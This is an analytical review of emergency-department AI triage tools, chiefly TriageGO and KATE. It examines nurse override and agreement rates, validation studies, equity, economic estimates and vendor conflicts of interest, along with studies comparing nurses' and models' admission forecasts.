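The public accounts of the paper (the press report, the economic study and the iatroX summary) don't give the overall agreement rate, how much it varied between nurses, or the cut-offs that defined high and low agreement. A "low-agreement" nurse might have accepted half of the recommendations or four in five. The 85% agreement rate from Hopkins can't be used instead, because the sites had different models and different patients. The accounts also don't give either group's sensitivity or specificity (the share of patients not needing critical care who were not triaged as high acuity).

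According to the press report, the high-agreement group "generally" outperformed the algorithm alone, and the low-agreement group "universally" did worse than it.

When a nurse accepts a recommendation, the nurse and the algorithm get the same score for that patient, so each group's gain or loss relative to the algorithm came from its overrides. The few overrides by high-agreement nurses raised their score on balance, and the more numerous ones by low-agreement nurses lowered theirs. This assumes that the researchers scored the algorithm on the same patients each group triaged. If they used its score across all visits, differences between the groups' patients could explain some of the gap.

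If "universally" covers both sensitivity and specificity, the low-agreement nurses did worse than the algorithm on both. Lower sensitivity would mean they moved more critical patients out of high acuity than into it, and lower specificity would mean they moved more patients who didn't need critical care into high acuity than out of it. Caution doesn't explain both results, because it raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. Pressure to empty the waiting room doesn't explain them either, because it has the opposite effect.

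This invented example of how this could look uses the department described earlier, where 50 of 1,000 patients need critical care. The software rates 250 patients as high acuity, including 40 of those 50.

| | Algorithm alone | High-agreement nurses | Low-agreement nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved up into high acuity | – | 20, of whom 4 critical | 100, of whom 3 critical |
| Moved down out of high acuity | – | 30, of whom 1 critical | 90, of whom 8 critical |
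| Agreement on the high-acuity split | – | 95% | 81% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 86% | 70% |
| Specificity | 77.9% | 79.3% | 76.3% |

The low-agreement nurses in this example did better than chance. Moving 100 patients up at random would have caught one or two critical patients, and they caught three. Moving 90 down at random would have missed about 14, and they missed eight. They still did harm, because in 190 cases they replaced the software's fairly good sorting of patients with a somewhat worse one. So a hospital shouldn't assume that nurses whose overrides do harm are careless or incompetent. They may have ordinary judgement but too often overrule software that is right more often than they are.

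### Skilled nurses would agree more anyway

Taylor and colleagues acknowledge the main caveat, that the high-agreement nurses may have "possessed greater clinical acumen independent of the CDS" (clinical decision support, the tool), which would have helped them judge when to follow its recommendations.

Differences in nurses' skill alone can produce the whole pattern. Suppose that triage is a single yes-or-no decision and that the algorithm is right for 80% of patients. Two nurses never look at its recommendations. One is right for 90% of patients and the other for 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated to the algorithm's.

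The better nurse will match the algorithm for 74% of patients (both right for 72%, both wrong for 2%), and the weaker nurse will match it for 62% (both right for 56%, both wrong for 6%). The nurse who agrees with the algorithm more often is therefore more accurate than it, and the other is less accurate. This is the same pattern as at Yale, even though the tool influenced neither nurse.

The Yale nurses evidently looked at the screen, since the triage levels shifted so much after the launch. But the example shows that agreement with a reasonably accurate tool should be linked to good triage whether or not agreeing improves triage.

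Explanations other than skill are also possible. Each department had its own model, so the high-agreement nurses may have worked mostly where the model fitted its patients well and only the obvious cases needed correcting. Experience with the tool could matter too, since a nurse who worked only in the first weeks after the launch would have had less time to learn when to trust it.

The hospitals already have data that could help show whether the gap came from the nurses' skill or from how they used the tool. Many of the same nurses presumably triaged patients in the 180 days before the launch, when none of them saw a recommendation. If the nurses who later agreed often were already better at spotting critical patients, skill would explain much of the gap. If the two groups were equally good before the launch and differed only afterward, their use of the tool would be a more plausible explanation.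 The press report doesn't mention such a check, and the wording of the caveat suggests that the researchers hadn't ruled out skill.

### Would more agreement help?

iatroX draws the lesson that the tool is most effective when clinicians "trust and engage with it", and advises hospitals to train their staff accordingly. The training may well be a good idea, but the study doesn't show that more agreement would improve triage.

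If every nurse had accepted every recommendation, their results would have been identical to the algorithm's. This would have worsened the high-agreement group's results on most measures and improved the low-agreement group's, at least by the outcomes the researchers used. It would therefore be poor advice to tell the high-agreement nurses, who were doing best, to agree more often.

If a manager asks the others to override less, the result depends on which overrides they stop making. In the invented example, the low-agreement nurses agreed with the software on whether a patient was high-acuity in 81% of cases, and they caught 70% of the critical patients.

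- If they stop moving patients down out of high acuity, agreement rises to 90% and sensitivity rises to 86%. Specificity falls to 67.7%, because they still move many people up unnecessarily.
- If they stop moving patients up into high acuity, agreement rises to 91% and sensitivity *falls* to 64%.

The agreement rate rises by about the same amount in both cases, but in the second the department misses three more critical patients than before. Nurses under pressure to agree might well choose the second course because an upward override, unlike a downward override, often means asking a crowded department for a bed.

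A hospital acting on the Yale result could start by reviewing charts with its low-agreement nurses, looking at patients whom the software put at level 1 or 2 and the nurses moved down. If those nurses did catch fewer critical patients than the algorithm, some of the harm must be among these cases. Reviewing them would be more useful than giving every nurse a target agreement rate.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that keeping humans in the decision is critical and point to a possible synergy between nurses and software. The high-agreement group's results support that, but the public accounts don't report whether the nursing staff as a whole, including those between the high- and low-agreement groups, did better than the algorithm alone. If the low-agreement nurses saw enough of the patients, overrides could have done net harm across the three departments even though the best nurses' overrides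 helped.

### What happened to patients afterwards

The researchers used in-hospital deaths and intensive care admissions to judge whether the triage level had been right. They didn't follow patients after the emergency department to find out whether they fared better with the tool in use, but they say future research should.

This matters most at the low-acuity levels. If nurses had kept assigning levels 4 and 5 to 23.9% of patients after the launch, about 21,800 patients would have received those levels. Instead, 32,300 did, so roughly 10,500 more patients went into the groups that departments usually treat quickly and send home.

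Most of the extra low-acuity patients were surely fine. But a hypothetical 45-year-old man with back pain and a slight fever might get level 4, go through the fast track and be home within two hours, then be admitted to another hospital three days later with a spinal infection. Because he didn't die in the first hospital or go to its intensive care unit, the study would count level 4 as correct. If this happened to one in a thousand of the extra low-acuity patients, there would be about ten such cases in six months, and the study would have detected none of them.

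The Becker's notice nevertheless advertises "safe reclassification of 18.7% of mid-acuity patients". The 18.7% is the relative fall in the share of patients at level 3. It is a net figure, so the number of patients who got a different level may have been larger, and it does not show that the change was safe.

For the same reason, the study probably misses some of the nurses' best overrides. A nurse who refused to put the man with back pain at level 4 might have got him a scan and antibiotics the same day. If he then spent a week on an ordinary ward, his critical-care outcome would be the same as if the nurse had accepted the recommendation.

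### Chest pain

*Accelerated Chest Pain Treatment With Artificial Intelligence-Informed, Risk-Driven Triage* (2024), a quality improvement study in JAMA Internal Medicine by members of the same team, evaluated the use of AI to speed up triage for patients with chest pain, one of the most common complaints. The title implies that treatment became faster, but the one-sentence abstract gives only the study's purpose, with no figures for waiting times or overrides.

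If the tool separated patients with chest pain more sharply by risk, that could explain how treatment became faster even as chest pain became more common among low-acuity patients. Chest pain worries triage nurses because a few patients who have it are having a heart attack, and ESI lets a nurse assign level 2 to anyone in a high-risk situation. A model that estimates risk can assign level 4 to a healthy 26-year-old whose chest hurts when he coughs, freeing a bed for a 68-year-old with diabetes and chest pain. The 26-year-old might also be treated sooner because he would go to the fast track, which moves quickly.

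Chest pain is also where a nurse's training and the tool are most likely to conflict. A nurse who raises the 26-year-old to level 2 is doing what many experienced colleagues would have done the year before, and in nearly all such cases the override will look unnecessary in hindsight. The public accounts of the research don't break down overrides by complaint, so it is unclear how often nurses did this, or whether the few young patients who had heart attacks were among those they moved up.

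### Race, language and insurance

Yale New Haven Hospital had reason to look at fairness. Yale Daily News' *Black, Hispanic and low-income patients deprioritized in YNHH emergency room lines* describes a study of more than 90,000 cases of queue jumping in its emergency department between 2017 and 2020, before the hospital began using the tool. Patients who were Black, Hispanic or Latino, Spanish-speaking or insured by Medicaid (the public programme for people on low incomes) were more likely to be passed over, to be treated in a hallway and to leave before their treatment was complete.

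Hinson, Levin and colleagues (2025) reported on the tool's effects on equity in a short Annals of Emergency Medicine article, *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence*. According to the webinar notice, the developers found that severe illness was detected more accurately, "especially for marginalized groups", but the notice gives no figures for any group. If that is right, the result is important, because better average accuracy could easily have benefited mainly patients whom triage already served well.

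Even with better acuity levels, staff could take one level 3 patient ahead of another who had arrived earlier.

Overrides could also widen or narrow the gaps between groups, and the final levels alone don't show which happened. If the software recommended level 3 for 100 White patients and 100 Black patients who were equally sick, and nurses raised 12 of the White patients to level 2 but only six of the Black patients, the overrides would create a disparity that wasn't in the recommendations. Conversely, software that learns from past intensive-care admissions may underestimate the risk for people whom doctors used to admit too rarely, and an attentive nurse could correct that. To find out, a hospital would have to count upward and downward overrides separately for each group, among patients who received the same recommendation.

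### What the faster flow was worth

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* estimates the financial value of the shorter stays. It uses 170,723 of the original visits, excluding the 2.2% in which patients left before a decision about their care. After the launch, visits rose by 9.6% without extra staff or space, and hospital revenue from them rose from $138.3 million to $153.7 million.

How much of that was profit depends on how one counts costs. The paper's "hospital management" model treats 70% of costs as fixed, since a department must pay for its staff and building however many patients come, and finds that the operating margin grew by $12.6 million. The "public policy" model assumes that every visit costs the same, which reduces the growth to $0.9 million. If a crowded department became 5% more efficient, the hospital could pay up to $66.02 per visit for the software before losing money under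 the first model, and up to $4.69 under the second.

The first model better describes how a hospital's bills work, but the paper probably attributes too much of the gain to the tool. Its calculations for crowded departments assume that a 5% shorter stay makes room for about 5% more patients. After adjustment, the median stay fell by 5%, but visits rose by nearly twice that percentage, so some of the extra visits, and the revenue from them, probably had another cause. One possibility is that visits were recovering from the pandemic, since emergency departments were very quiet for parts of it and the first "before" period began in late 2020. The paper does warn that its estimates depend on how much of the change in volume and length of stay was due to the tool.

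These findings give hospitals a reason to care about overrides that has little to do with accuracy, although they don't measure overrides directly. Much of the gain comes from sending more people through the fast track, and every time a nurse moves a patient up from level 4 to level 3, the fast track loses a patient and the main queue gains one. The model doesn't count the benefit of moving a critically ill patient out of the wrong queue, because it leaves out later hospital costs and the patient's point of view. A manager who judged overrides by this model alone would therefore see mostly their drawbacks.

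### Who stands to gain

According to their disclosure in ACEP Now, Levin and Hinson share royalties on the tool with Johns Hopkins University, which reviewed and approved the arrangement. Hinson also co-wrote the NEJM AI study. Danaher, the parent company of the firms that sell the tool, paid for the economic study. Four of that study's eight authors work or have worked for Danaher subsidiaries, and two others, including Taylor, report research funding from Beckman Coulter. The press report on the NEJM AI study doesn't mention royalties or funding.

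According to the equity article, no research grant funded the study and its authors carried it out as part of their jobs. Three of the seven had jobs at Beckman Coulter, which they list among their affiliations. Two of those three, Levin and Benjamin Steinhart, led the data analysis and also analysed the data for the economic study.

Yale staff also helped promote the tool. Beckman Coulter's *AI in Triage* (2023) advertises a talk by Chris Chmura, a Yale nurse and second author of the NEJM AI paper, about introducing TriageGO at the three departments. Its topics include standardising triage and "empowering the nurses to make the best decisions".

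These interests are a reason to want the missing agreement figures, because a company that sells triage software benefits if hospitals believe that good nurses are the ones who agree with the software. Taylor and colleagues weakened that message when they wrote that the high-agreement nurses may simply have been better at triage, but the webinar notice omits this caveat. The interests don't make the results wrong, and a hospital can hardly study a commercial tool without some contact with its maker.

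## KATE at UMass Memorial Health

UMass Memorial Health, a hospital system in central Massachusetts, uses a machine-learning tool called KATE. The nurse assigns an acuity level first, and KATE displays its own only if the two differ. At Johns Hopkins and Yale, by contrast, nurses saw the software's level before choosing their own. Neither UMass Memorial nor Mednition, the California company that makes KATE, has published how often nurses change their level after seeing KATE's.

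### What KATE predicts

TriageGO estimates a patient's risk of bad outcomes and converts it into an acuity level, while KATE predicts the ESI level directly. Ivanov, Wolf and colleagues (2020) defend this choice in *Improving Emergency Department ESI Acuity Assignment Using Machine Learning*, arguing that predicting outcomes can miss emergencies like opioid overdoses. Tools that predict outcomes also don't account for the resource count that separates levels 3, 4 and 5.

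The version they describe picks out medical terms from the nurse's free text by matching phrases to a standard medical dictionary. "Chest pain", "denies chest pain" and "history of myocardial infarction" become three separate inputs. The model also uses vital signs, pain score, age, medical history and medications, along with combined measures such as the number of vital signs in the danger zone. It then builds decision trees one after another, each focused on the cases earlier trees got wrong. The developers left out ethnicity and socio-economic status.

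### When the nurse sees KATE's level

James Lakes, Mednition's president, gave the clearest account of when KATE messages nurses in an interview with HIStalk (2025), a health technology site. The nurse first assesses the patient and sets an acuity level. KATE compares that level with its own and sends a message only if they differ, except in cases of suspected sepsis, when it sends an alert whatever level the nurse chose. The message explains why the levels differ, and the nurse can change the level or keep it. Nurses who keep it typically document their reasons.

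Worcester Business Journal's *Since becoming first in nation to implement new emergency room AI program* describes the same sequence at UMass Memorial. Credenza Health's *Should Your Facility Use KATE AI?*, a guide for hospital managers, adds that the response takes about eight seconds and that the charge nurse may also be notified of the discrepancy.

### How the order changes the figures

Suppose the acuity level a nurse first assigns matches KATE's in 750 of 1,000 visits. Nurses get an alert in the other 250, switch to KATE's level in 100, and keep their own in 150.

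| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alert rate | 250 of 1,000 visits | 25% |
| Revision rate | 100 of 250 alerts | 40% |
| Override rate among displayed recommendations | 150 of 250 alerts | 60% |
| Final agreement across all visits | 850 of 1,000 visits | 85% |

If KATE had displayed its level at the start of every visit, and nurses had assigned the same final levels, the hospital would have reported a 15% override rate, as Hopkins did. Because KATE displays its level for only some visits, the same 150 decisions are 60% of the recommendations displayed. A hospital could therefore truthfully report either that its nurses agreed with KATE in 85% of visits or that they rejected 60% of the recommendations they saw.

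KATE also has a different default from the Edmonton software. A nurse who does nothing keeps her own acuity level with KATE, whereas in Edmonton she accepted the software's. (TriageGO at Yale asked nurses to respond whether they agreed or disagreed.) A busy nurse who half agrees with the software might therefore be counted as accepting its level in Edmonton but rejecting it with KATE.

Some useful alerts would also be counted as refusals in a simple tally of whether the nurse changed the level. The Worcester Business Journal gives the example of a nurse who accidentally swaps a patient's heart rate and breathing rate, so KATE receives a heart rate of 18 and proposes a more urgent level. The alert is useful if it leads the nurse to correct the entry, even though the nurse rightly keeps level 3.

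Nurses may also mistake the absence of an alert for approval when their acuity level and KATE's are both wrong, or when KATE made no prediction. At Inspira Health, a New Jersey hospital system, KATE's predictions appeared on 80% of records before the launch and just over 90% after it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI and triage redesign*. On the remaining records, the absence of an alert would give no information about the patient, and it is unclear whether nurses could tell which records had no prediction.

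### The 2020 validation

The main published test of KATE used old records, so the nurses never saw its levels. Ivanov and colleagues randomly selected 800 test records from 147,052 usable visits in 2015 and 2016 to a community emergency department in the western United States and a trauma centre in the Midwest. Three clinicians independently assigned each record a level without seeing the nurse's. When they differed, they discussed the case and consulted the ESI handbook. They dropped 71 records because the notes were too thin or they couldn't agree, leaving 729.

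| Level the experts assigned | Records | KATE matched | Nurses matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 60.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 145 | 80.0% | 41.4% |
| 3 | 277 | 82.7% | 76.9% |
| 4 | 210 | 75.7% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 92 | 50.0% | 22.8% |
| All | 729 | 75.9% | 59.8% |

KATE under-triaged 9.7% of patients and nurses 19.8%. KATE also over-triaged fewer, at 14.4% against 20.4%.

#### The boundary between levels 2 and 3

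Ivanov and colleagues stress the boundary between levels 2 and 3, where they report an accuracy of 80% for KATE and 41.4% for nurses. These figures cover only one side of the boundary, the 145 patients whom the experts put at level 2. Nurses gave 84 of these patients a less urgent level, and KATE did so for 29. Of the 277 patients whom the experts put at level 3, nurses gave 22 a more urgent level, and KATE did so for 19.

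Counting patients on both sides of the line, KATE placed 89% of the 422 correctly and nurses placed 75%. This gap is smaller than the one between 80% and 41%, but it is still large, and KATE didn't achieve it by rating everyone as urgent.

#### How far to trust the experts' levels

The experts' acuity levels are a weak reference. Before discussion, each of the three agreed with the group's final consensus in only 72% to 78% of cases. They also had only the notes to work from.

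The clinical team had also reviewed 19,652 of the training records and corrected the levels it considered wrong. This made KATE more accurate on the test set, but it also trained KATE to triage like the clinicians whose judgments it was tested against. Mednition funded the study, and all but one of its authors were employees or contract employees of the company.

The researchers picked those training records because an early version of KATE had given a different level from the nurse, which is when the finished product would send an alert. The clinicians changed the nurse's level in 59% of these cases and kept it in 41%. If nurses had accepted every alert from that early version, they would have abandoned a level the clinicians agreed with about four times in ten. The final model learned from the corrections and presumably does better, but a nurse who keeps her level after an alert may still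 be right.

In the test, KATE chose the right level for about 117 more of the 729 patients than the nurses did. The two must therefore have disagreed on at least 16% of patients, so alerts would appear at least that often. The true share could be much higher, since each was sometimes right when the other was wrong.

#### From old records to live use

Chief Healthcare Executive's *Mednition Raises $10M for AI-Powered Clinical Decision Support Tool* reports that KATE could improve triage accuracy by 26.9% overall and up to 93.2% for high-acuity patients. These are the same results in relative terms (75.9 is 26.9% more than 59.8). Nurses would get that improvement only if they adopted KATE's level every time. In *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, a review of 27 studies, Ashour and El-Banna (2026) warn more generally that a model's ability to separate sick patients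 from others doesn't establish that it improves outcomes or is ready for use.

### The rollout at UMass Memorial

The hospital began piloting KATE in February 2023 in the emergency departments at its University and Memorial campuses. In April 2025, UMass Memorial Health announced that five more departments would use it: two at HealthAlliance-Clinton Hospital, two at Harrington Hospital and one at Marlborough Hospital.

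Ken Shanahan, the senior director of emergency medicine, had been looking for help with a crowded waiting room. The pandemic and a nurses' strike at a neighbouring hospital had brought in more patients, while experienced staff were leaving for travel jobs. He wanted a tool that wouldn't change how nurses did triage.

Nurses feared that managers would use KATE to punish mistakes. Experienced staff also worried about wrong advice and their own liability, according to TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage*. Hospital leaders assured the union that nurses would have the final say and wouldn't get into trouble for overriding the software.

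Shanahan says experience won the nurses over. *Facing ED headwinds, UMass Memorial found relief in triage overhaul*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that on KATE's first day, an alert caught the same triage error that had led to an earlier safety investigation, and the nurse corrected the level immediately. Within the first few weeks, another nurse disagreed with KATE about how sick a patient was. The patient had a seizure about 20 minutes later, and the nurse regretted the decision.

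Both stories may be true and still be a poor guide to whether nurses should follow alerts, because people don't retell cases in which a nurse kept her original acuity level and the patient went home. Shanahan himself says a nurse may have good reason to keep her level, for example when a patient with a high heart rate has told her that hospitals make him anxious.

### Accuracy of 55%, then 65%

The hospital says the accuracy of its ESI levels rose from 55% before KATE to 65% about 18 months after the launch. Shanahan later told TechTarget that it had reached "65%, 70%". The Worcester Business Journal gives a national average of about 60%, from a study in the Journal of Emergency Nursing. That study appears to be the KATE validation, which reported a similar figure. If so, the "national" average comes from 729 records at two hospitals.

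Neither account explains how UMass Memorial decided which levels were accurate. Expert review of thousands of charts is slow, so the hospital may have used KATE's own levels as the standard. The Emergency Nurses Association's *ENA Study* (2023) summarises an earlier study in which researchers scored nurses' triage levels against KATE's for more than 9,600 patients with heart attacks or heart failure. One of the study's two authors worked for Mednition.

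If UMass Memorial did the same, its accuracy figure is an agreement rate, which would rise whenever nurses adopted KATE's level, whether or not KATE was right. The figure would also give a rough idea of how often nurses changed their level after an alert. If nurses' first levels stayed as they were before the launch, 45% of visits would have produced an alert. To raise agreement from 55% to 65%, nurses would have had to switch to KATE's level in 10 of every 45 alerts, or 22%. To reach 70%, they would have had to switch in a third. This is guesswork, and the hospital may well have used another standard.

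The levels nurses first assigned probably changed too. UMass Memorial has a rapid-flow area for patients who need only a couple of hours of care. Shanahan says some nurses used to assign sicker patients less urgent levels so that they would be seen there faster, but that nurses no longer do this. Nurses who expect an alert may well choose the right level to begin with, which would raise accuracy without any revisions.

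The hospital also reports fewer patients leaving without being seen and fewer safety reports about triage. These figures have no control group, and TechTarget notes that other improvement projects were running at the same time. An internal review found that KATE could have flagged sepsis an hour earlier than the usual process. This finding is about sepsis detection, not acuity recommendations, and it doesn't show what nurses would have done with the alert.

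### Direction, and figures from other hospitals

Nearly all the published examples are of changes to a more urgent level. In one, a patient with a fever doesn't mention an immune disorder, but KATE finds it in the record and the nurse makes the level more urgent. Lakes gives the example of a nurse who chooses level 3 when KATE recommends level 2.

The only counts that suggest revisions to both more and less urgent levels come from the 2019 product launch at Adventist Health White Memorial in Los Angeles. *Mednition KATE Decision Support Solution* (My TechDecisions, 2019) reports that 500 high-risk patients avoided the waiting room and 250 patients went to the fast track instead. Mednition's announcement gave no period or total number of visits, so revision rates can't be calculated from these counts. They do suggest that KATE sometimes advised a less urgent level.

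Inspira, which adopted KATE in mid-2024, reports that under-triage of high-risk patients fell from 51.1% to 39.9%. The figures come from a sponsored article, and Inspira also introduced two new nursing roles alongside the software. Even with alerts in place, about two in five high-risk patients still got a level that wasn't urgent enough by Inspira's measure. Either nurses often kept their levels after an alert, or KATE often failed to send one.

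Inspira's managers also use dashboards of each nurse's performance to decide who needs more teaching. If those dashboards score nurses on their agreement with KATE, a nurse who rejects an incorrect alert would lower her score.

A claim from Adventist Health, a California hospital group, comes closest to linking KATE's alerts with accuracy. Its chief nurse, Jacalyn Liebowitz, said in AONL's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Nursing* (2022), a panel discussion that Mednition sponsored, that nurses' accuracy improved by 21% if they followed the alerts. She didn't say how often they followed them or what standard she used to judge accuracy. She also warned that clinicians start to filter out alerts if too many are false.

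Two more recent announcements give no revision rate. The American Hospital Association's *Hospitals Are Harnessing AI to Enhance Patient Safety* (2025) credits KATE with more accurate triage at Adventist HealthCare in Maryland, a separate organisation. Mednition's *KATE AI Wins HIMSS25 Best in Show for Hospital Capacity Crisis Solution* (2025) claims a twofold improvement in identifying high-risk patients.

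Mednition should be able to calculate how often nurses accept or override KATE's alerts. The company reported that KATE was in use at 34 hospital sites with more than 1.5 million visits a year. If alerts appeared in only 16% of those visits, the minimum from the validation, there would be about 240,000 alerts a year. Lakes says that Mednition's doctors and nurses already review the reasons nurses give for not acting on alerts.

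## Studies in which nurses did not see the algorithm's answer

Some studies compare nurses' decisions with those of an algorithm whose answers the nurses never saw. These studies measure disagreement rather than overrides, so they can't show how nurses respond to advice. They do show where the two differ and whether nurses have information the algorithm lacks. Without such information, nurses are unlikely to improve a recommendation by overriding it.

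### Admission forecasts at Mount Sinai

In September and October 2024, triage nurses at six Mount Sinai emergency departments in New York had to predict, yes or no, at the end of each triage whether the patient would be admitted. Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, compared their answers with a machine-learning model's predictions for the same 46,912 visits. The model was trained on about 1.8 million earlier visits. One part used age, vital signs, medical history and similar data, and another processed the text of the triage note. Together they gave each patient a probability of admission, and the main comparison counted anything above 30% as a yes.

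Sensitivity and specificity here refer to admission, not critical care.

| | Nurses | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.6% | 85.4% |
| Sensitivity | 64.8% | 70.8% |
| Specificity | 85.7% | 88.9% |
| "Yes" forecasts that were right | 52.2% | 60.6% |

The model did better than the nurses on every measure. It identified about 540 more of the 9,123 admissions, with about 1,200 fewer false alarms.

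Accuracy is a poor measure of how useful either forecast was, though. Only 19.4% of these patients needed a hospital bed, so someone who answered "no" every time would have been right for 80.6% of them, one percentage point less than the nurses. The nurses' answers were still informative, because about half of the patients they expected to be admitted were admitted, compared with 9% of those they expected to go home.

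#### What adding the nurse's answer tested

Nover and colleagues then combined the two forecasts by a vote. They counted the model's answer as a yes if it gave admission a probability of at least 50%, added the nurse's answer, and predicted admission if more than half of the votes were yes. The combination was right for 86.2% of patients and the model alone for 86.7%. They concluded that the nurses' predictions added nothing to the model.

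This finding is narrow because the model already used the nurses' judgement. Its inputs included the ESI level the nurse had just assigned, which was one of the three strongest single predictors, and the note she had written. If a nurse saw that a patient was grey and sweating, she may well have written it down or chosen a more urgent level, and the model would have had that information. The study therefore tested whether a yes-or-no answer added anything to what the nurse had already recorded, not how well a model works without nurses.

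A vote is also a crude way to combine forecasts. If the model and the nurse had one vote each, "more than half" means that both had to predict admission. In an invented example, the model gives each of 100 patients a 70% chance of admission, and 70 are admitted. The nurse answers "yes" for 60 patients, of whom 48 are admitted, and "no" for 40, of whom 22 are admitted. Her answers carry information, since 80% of the "yes" group are admitted but only 55% of the "no" group. But the model alone predicts admission for all 100 patients and is right for 70, while the vote is right for only 66 (the 48, plus the 18 "no" patients who were not admitted). A fairer test would have used the nurse's answer to adjust the model's probability.

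#### Overruling the model only when sure

If Mount Sinai's nurses had seen the model's forecasts and overridden every one they disagreed with, the final forecasts would have been their own, with about 1,750 more errors than the model's. But in practice nurses override selectively. A nurse who sees an unexpected recommendation may realise that she has missed something, or may accept it because she isn't sure.

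An older study suggests that the nurse's certainty matters a good deal. Cameron, Ireland and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting admission at triage*, had nurses at one hospital mark the probability of admission on a 100-millimetre line for 1,829 attendances. They compared these estimates with the Glasgow Admission Prediction Score, a simple score generated automatically from triage data. The table separates the visits where nurses were at least 95% certain that the patient would, or would not, be admitted. The share of visits in each column and the score's 88% are calculated from the published figures.

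| Share of forecasts that were right | Nurse certain (about 43% of visits) | Nurse less certain (about 57%) | All visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 92.4% | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Score | about 88% | 75.1% | 80.6% |
| Score, overruled when the nurse was certain | 92.4% | 75.1% | 82.5% |

Nurses were less accurate than the score overall, but letting them overrule it when they were certain was more accurate than relying on either alone. The gain was modest, at about 35 more correct forecasts in 1,829. The researchers applied this rule after the nurses had made their forecasts, so nobody knows whether a nurse who was 95% certain would have stayed that certain after seeing a score that contradicted her forecast.

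Mount Sinai's nurses answered only yes or no when predicting whether a patient would be admitted, so this analysis cannot be repeated there. A nurse who thought a patient was 51% likely to be admitted gave the same answer as one who was certain. Hospitals that want to know which overrides to trust could ask nurses how sure they are when they override.

### Why an admission forecast is not an acuity level

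An acuity level indicates how soon a patient needs care, not where the patient will go afterwards. An 84-year-old who has an infected leg and can't manage at home may be almost certain to need a hospital bed but still able to wait safely for an hour to see a doctor.

In Mount Sinai's own records, triage level and admission are only loosely linked. Over nearly six years, its hospitals admitted 64.8% of patients at level 1, 38.6% at level 2, 16.0% at level 3, 1.9% at level 4 and 0.5% at level 5. Although the rate falls steadily, as it should, most level 2 patients went home, and half of all admitted patients had been at level 3. These patients' triage levels were not necessarily wrong.

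The definition of admission matters too. Nover and colleagues didn't count a stay in an emergency department observation unit as an admission, so a patient with chest pain who stayed there overnight for repeat blood tests counted as not admitted.

A yes-or-no forecast also can't represent most of the changes nurses make to acuity levels. Admission is unlikely at both levels 3 and 4, so a nurse who moves a patient from one to the other would usually forecast "no" either way. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care* (2025), the Mount Sinai model is meant to give staff earlier notice of admissions and reduce boarding, when admitted patients wait in the emergency department for a bed. Unlike TriageGO, it wasn't built to assign acuity levels.

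Nover and colleagues break down the nurses' forecasts by the ESI level the nurses had assigned, but the breakdown is probably unreliable. Its numbers add up to 19.2% of patients forecast for admission, while the paper's text gives 24.2%. The lower figure is almost the same as the actual admission rate, so the column may show admissions instead of forecasts. That would explain why the breakdown makes nurses look extremely well calibrated at every level.

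### Five years of nurses' forecasts in Ontario

Nurses at a community hospital in Ontario also forecast admissions, for much longer but with less success. *Accuracy of Triage Nurses in Predicting Patient Admissions* (Armstrong, Kanter-Eivin and colleagues, 2025) covers 134,891 visits between March 2019 and July 2024. The hospital had added "predicted admission y/n" to the triage screen so that occupational therapists and discharge planners could see likely inpatients early. The study measures how well nurses forecast admissions during ordinary work, but not disagreement with an algorithm, because no algorithm made a competing forecast.

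BestBETs, a collection of short reviews of evidence in emergency medicine, lists two earlier studies that help to put the results in context.

| | Visits | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdgate and colleagues, Australia, 2007 | 1,342 | 65.1% | 83.3% |
| Beardsell and Robinson, UK, 2010 | 2,848 | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Mount Sinai, 2024 | 46,912 | 64.8% | 85.7% |
| Ontario, 2019–2024 | 134,891 | 36.6% | 93.7% |

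The first three studies are very similar. Ontario's nurses failed to predict nearly two thirds of admissions, and their 85.8% accuracy was slightly lower than the 86.3% they would have got by predicting that no patient would be admitted. As at Mount Sinai, the nurses' predictions still had some value, since 47.9% of the patients they expected to be admitted needed admission, compared with 9.7% of the rest.

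Part of the difference is that the Ontario nurses predicted admission less readily, which by itself lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. They predicted admission for 10.5% of patients when 13.7% needed it, while Mount Sinai's nurses predicted it for 24% when 19.4% needed it.

Ontario's definition of admission was also unusually broad. It included transfers, deaths in the department, and patients who returned for any reason within 30 days and needed admission. No triage nurse could foresee all of these. But the results barely changed when Armstrong and colleagues shortened the 30-day period or excluded return visits, so the definition isn't the main explanation.

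Effort may matter more. The Ontario nurses had no training in forecasting and got no feedback, and their answers did not immediately affect care in the emergency department. Armstrong and colleagues argue that nurses in earlier studies may have tried harder because they knew researchers were watching. The monthly figures partly fit this explanation. Sensitivity peaked at 53% in April 2019, soon after the forecasts began, and was as low as 28% in December 2021. The Mount Sinai study lasted only two months, and the hospitals had briefed every triage nurse about it.

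This is a reason for caution about any short trial in which nurses record their own judgement alongside an algorithm's, because after a few years they might put much less thought into those judgements. Overrides differ from the Ontario forecasts, though, because they change what happens to the patient.

#### Which nurses and which patients

Individual nurses' sensitivity in Ontario ranged from 0% to 100%. Some of the extreme results are probably chance, because the analysis included nurses with as few as 50 forecasts, and 50 typical patients would include only about seven admissions. Others may come from nurses who almost never answered "yes". Armstrong and colleagues suggest that doctors pay particular attention to the forecasts of the better nurses, but a hospital would first need to check that the same nurses did well on a fresh set of patients.

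The differences between complaints are more useful. The nurses were relatively good at spotting admissions among patients with confusion, reduced consciousness or bizarre behaviour, and among those with concerns about their welfare or social situation. A nurse can recognise these problems by talking to the patient or family, and they may not affect vital signs, so they are a plausible place to look for overrides that improve on an algorithm. However, doctors may admit a large share of such patients, which would make it easier to be right when predicting admission. The study also had no algorithm to compare the nurses with.

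Another limitation is that nurses recorded no forecast for 17% of visits. The share was nearly half for patients at CTAS level 1, probably because nurses triaged some of the sickest patients on paper. This makes the study least informative about the patients for whom a wrong triage level would be most dangerous.

### A rule-based ESI algorithm at four departments

In a February 2026 preprint, Romero Milà and colleagues turned the ESI criteria into a rule-based algorithm, ran it on the records of 1.4 million visits to four US emergency departments, and compared its acuity levels with those the nurses had assigned. The nurses had assigned level 3 to about half of the patients the algorithm put at level 2.

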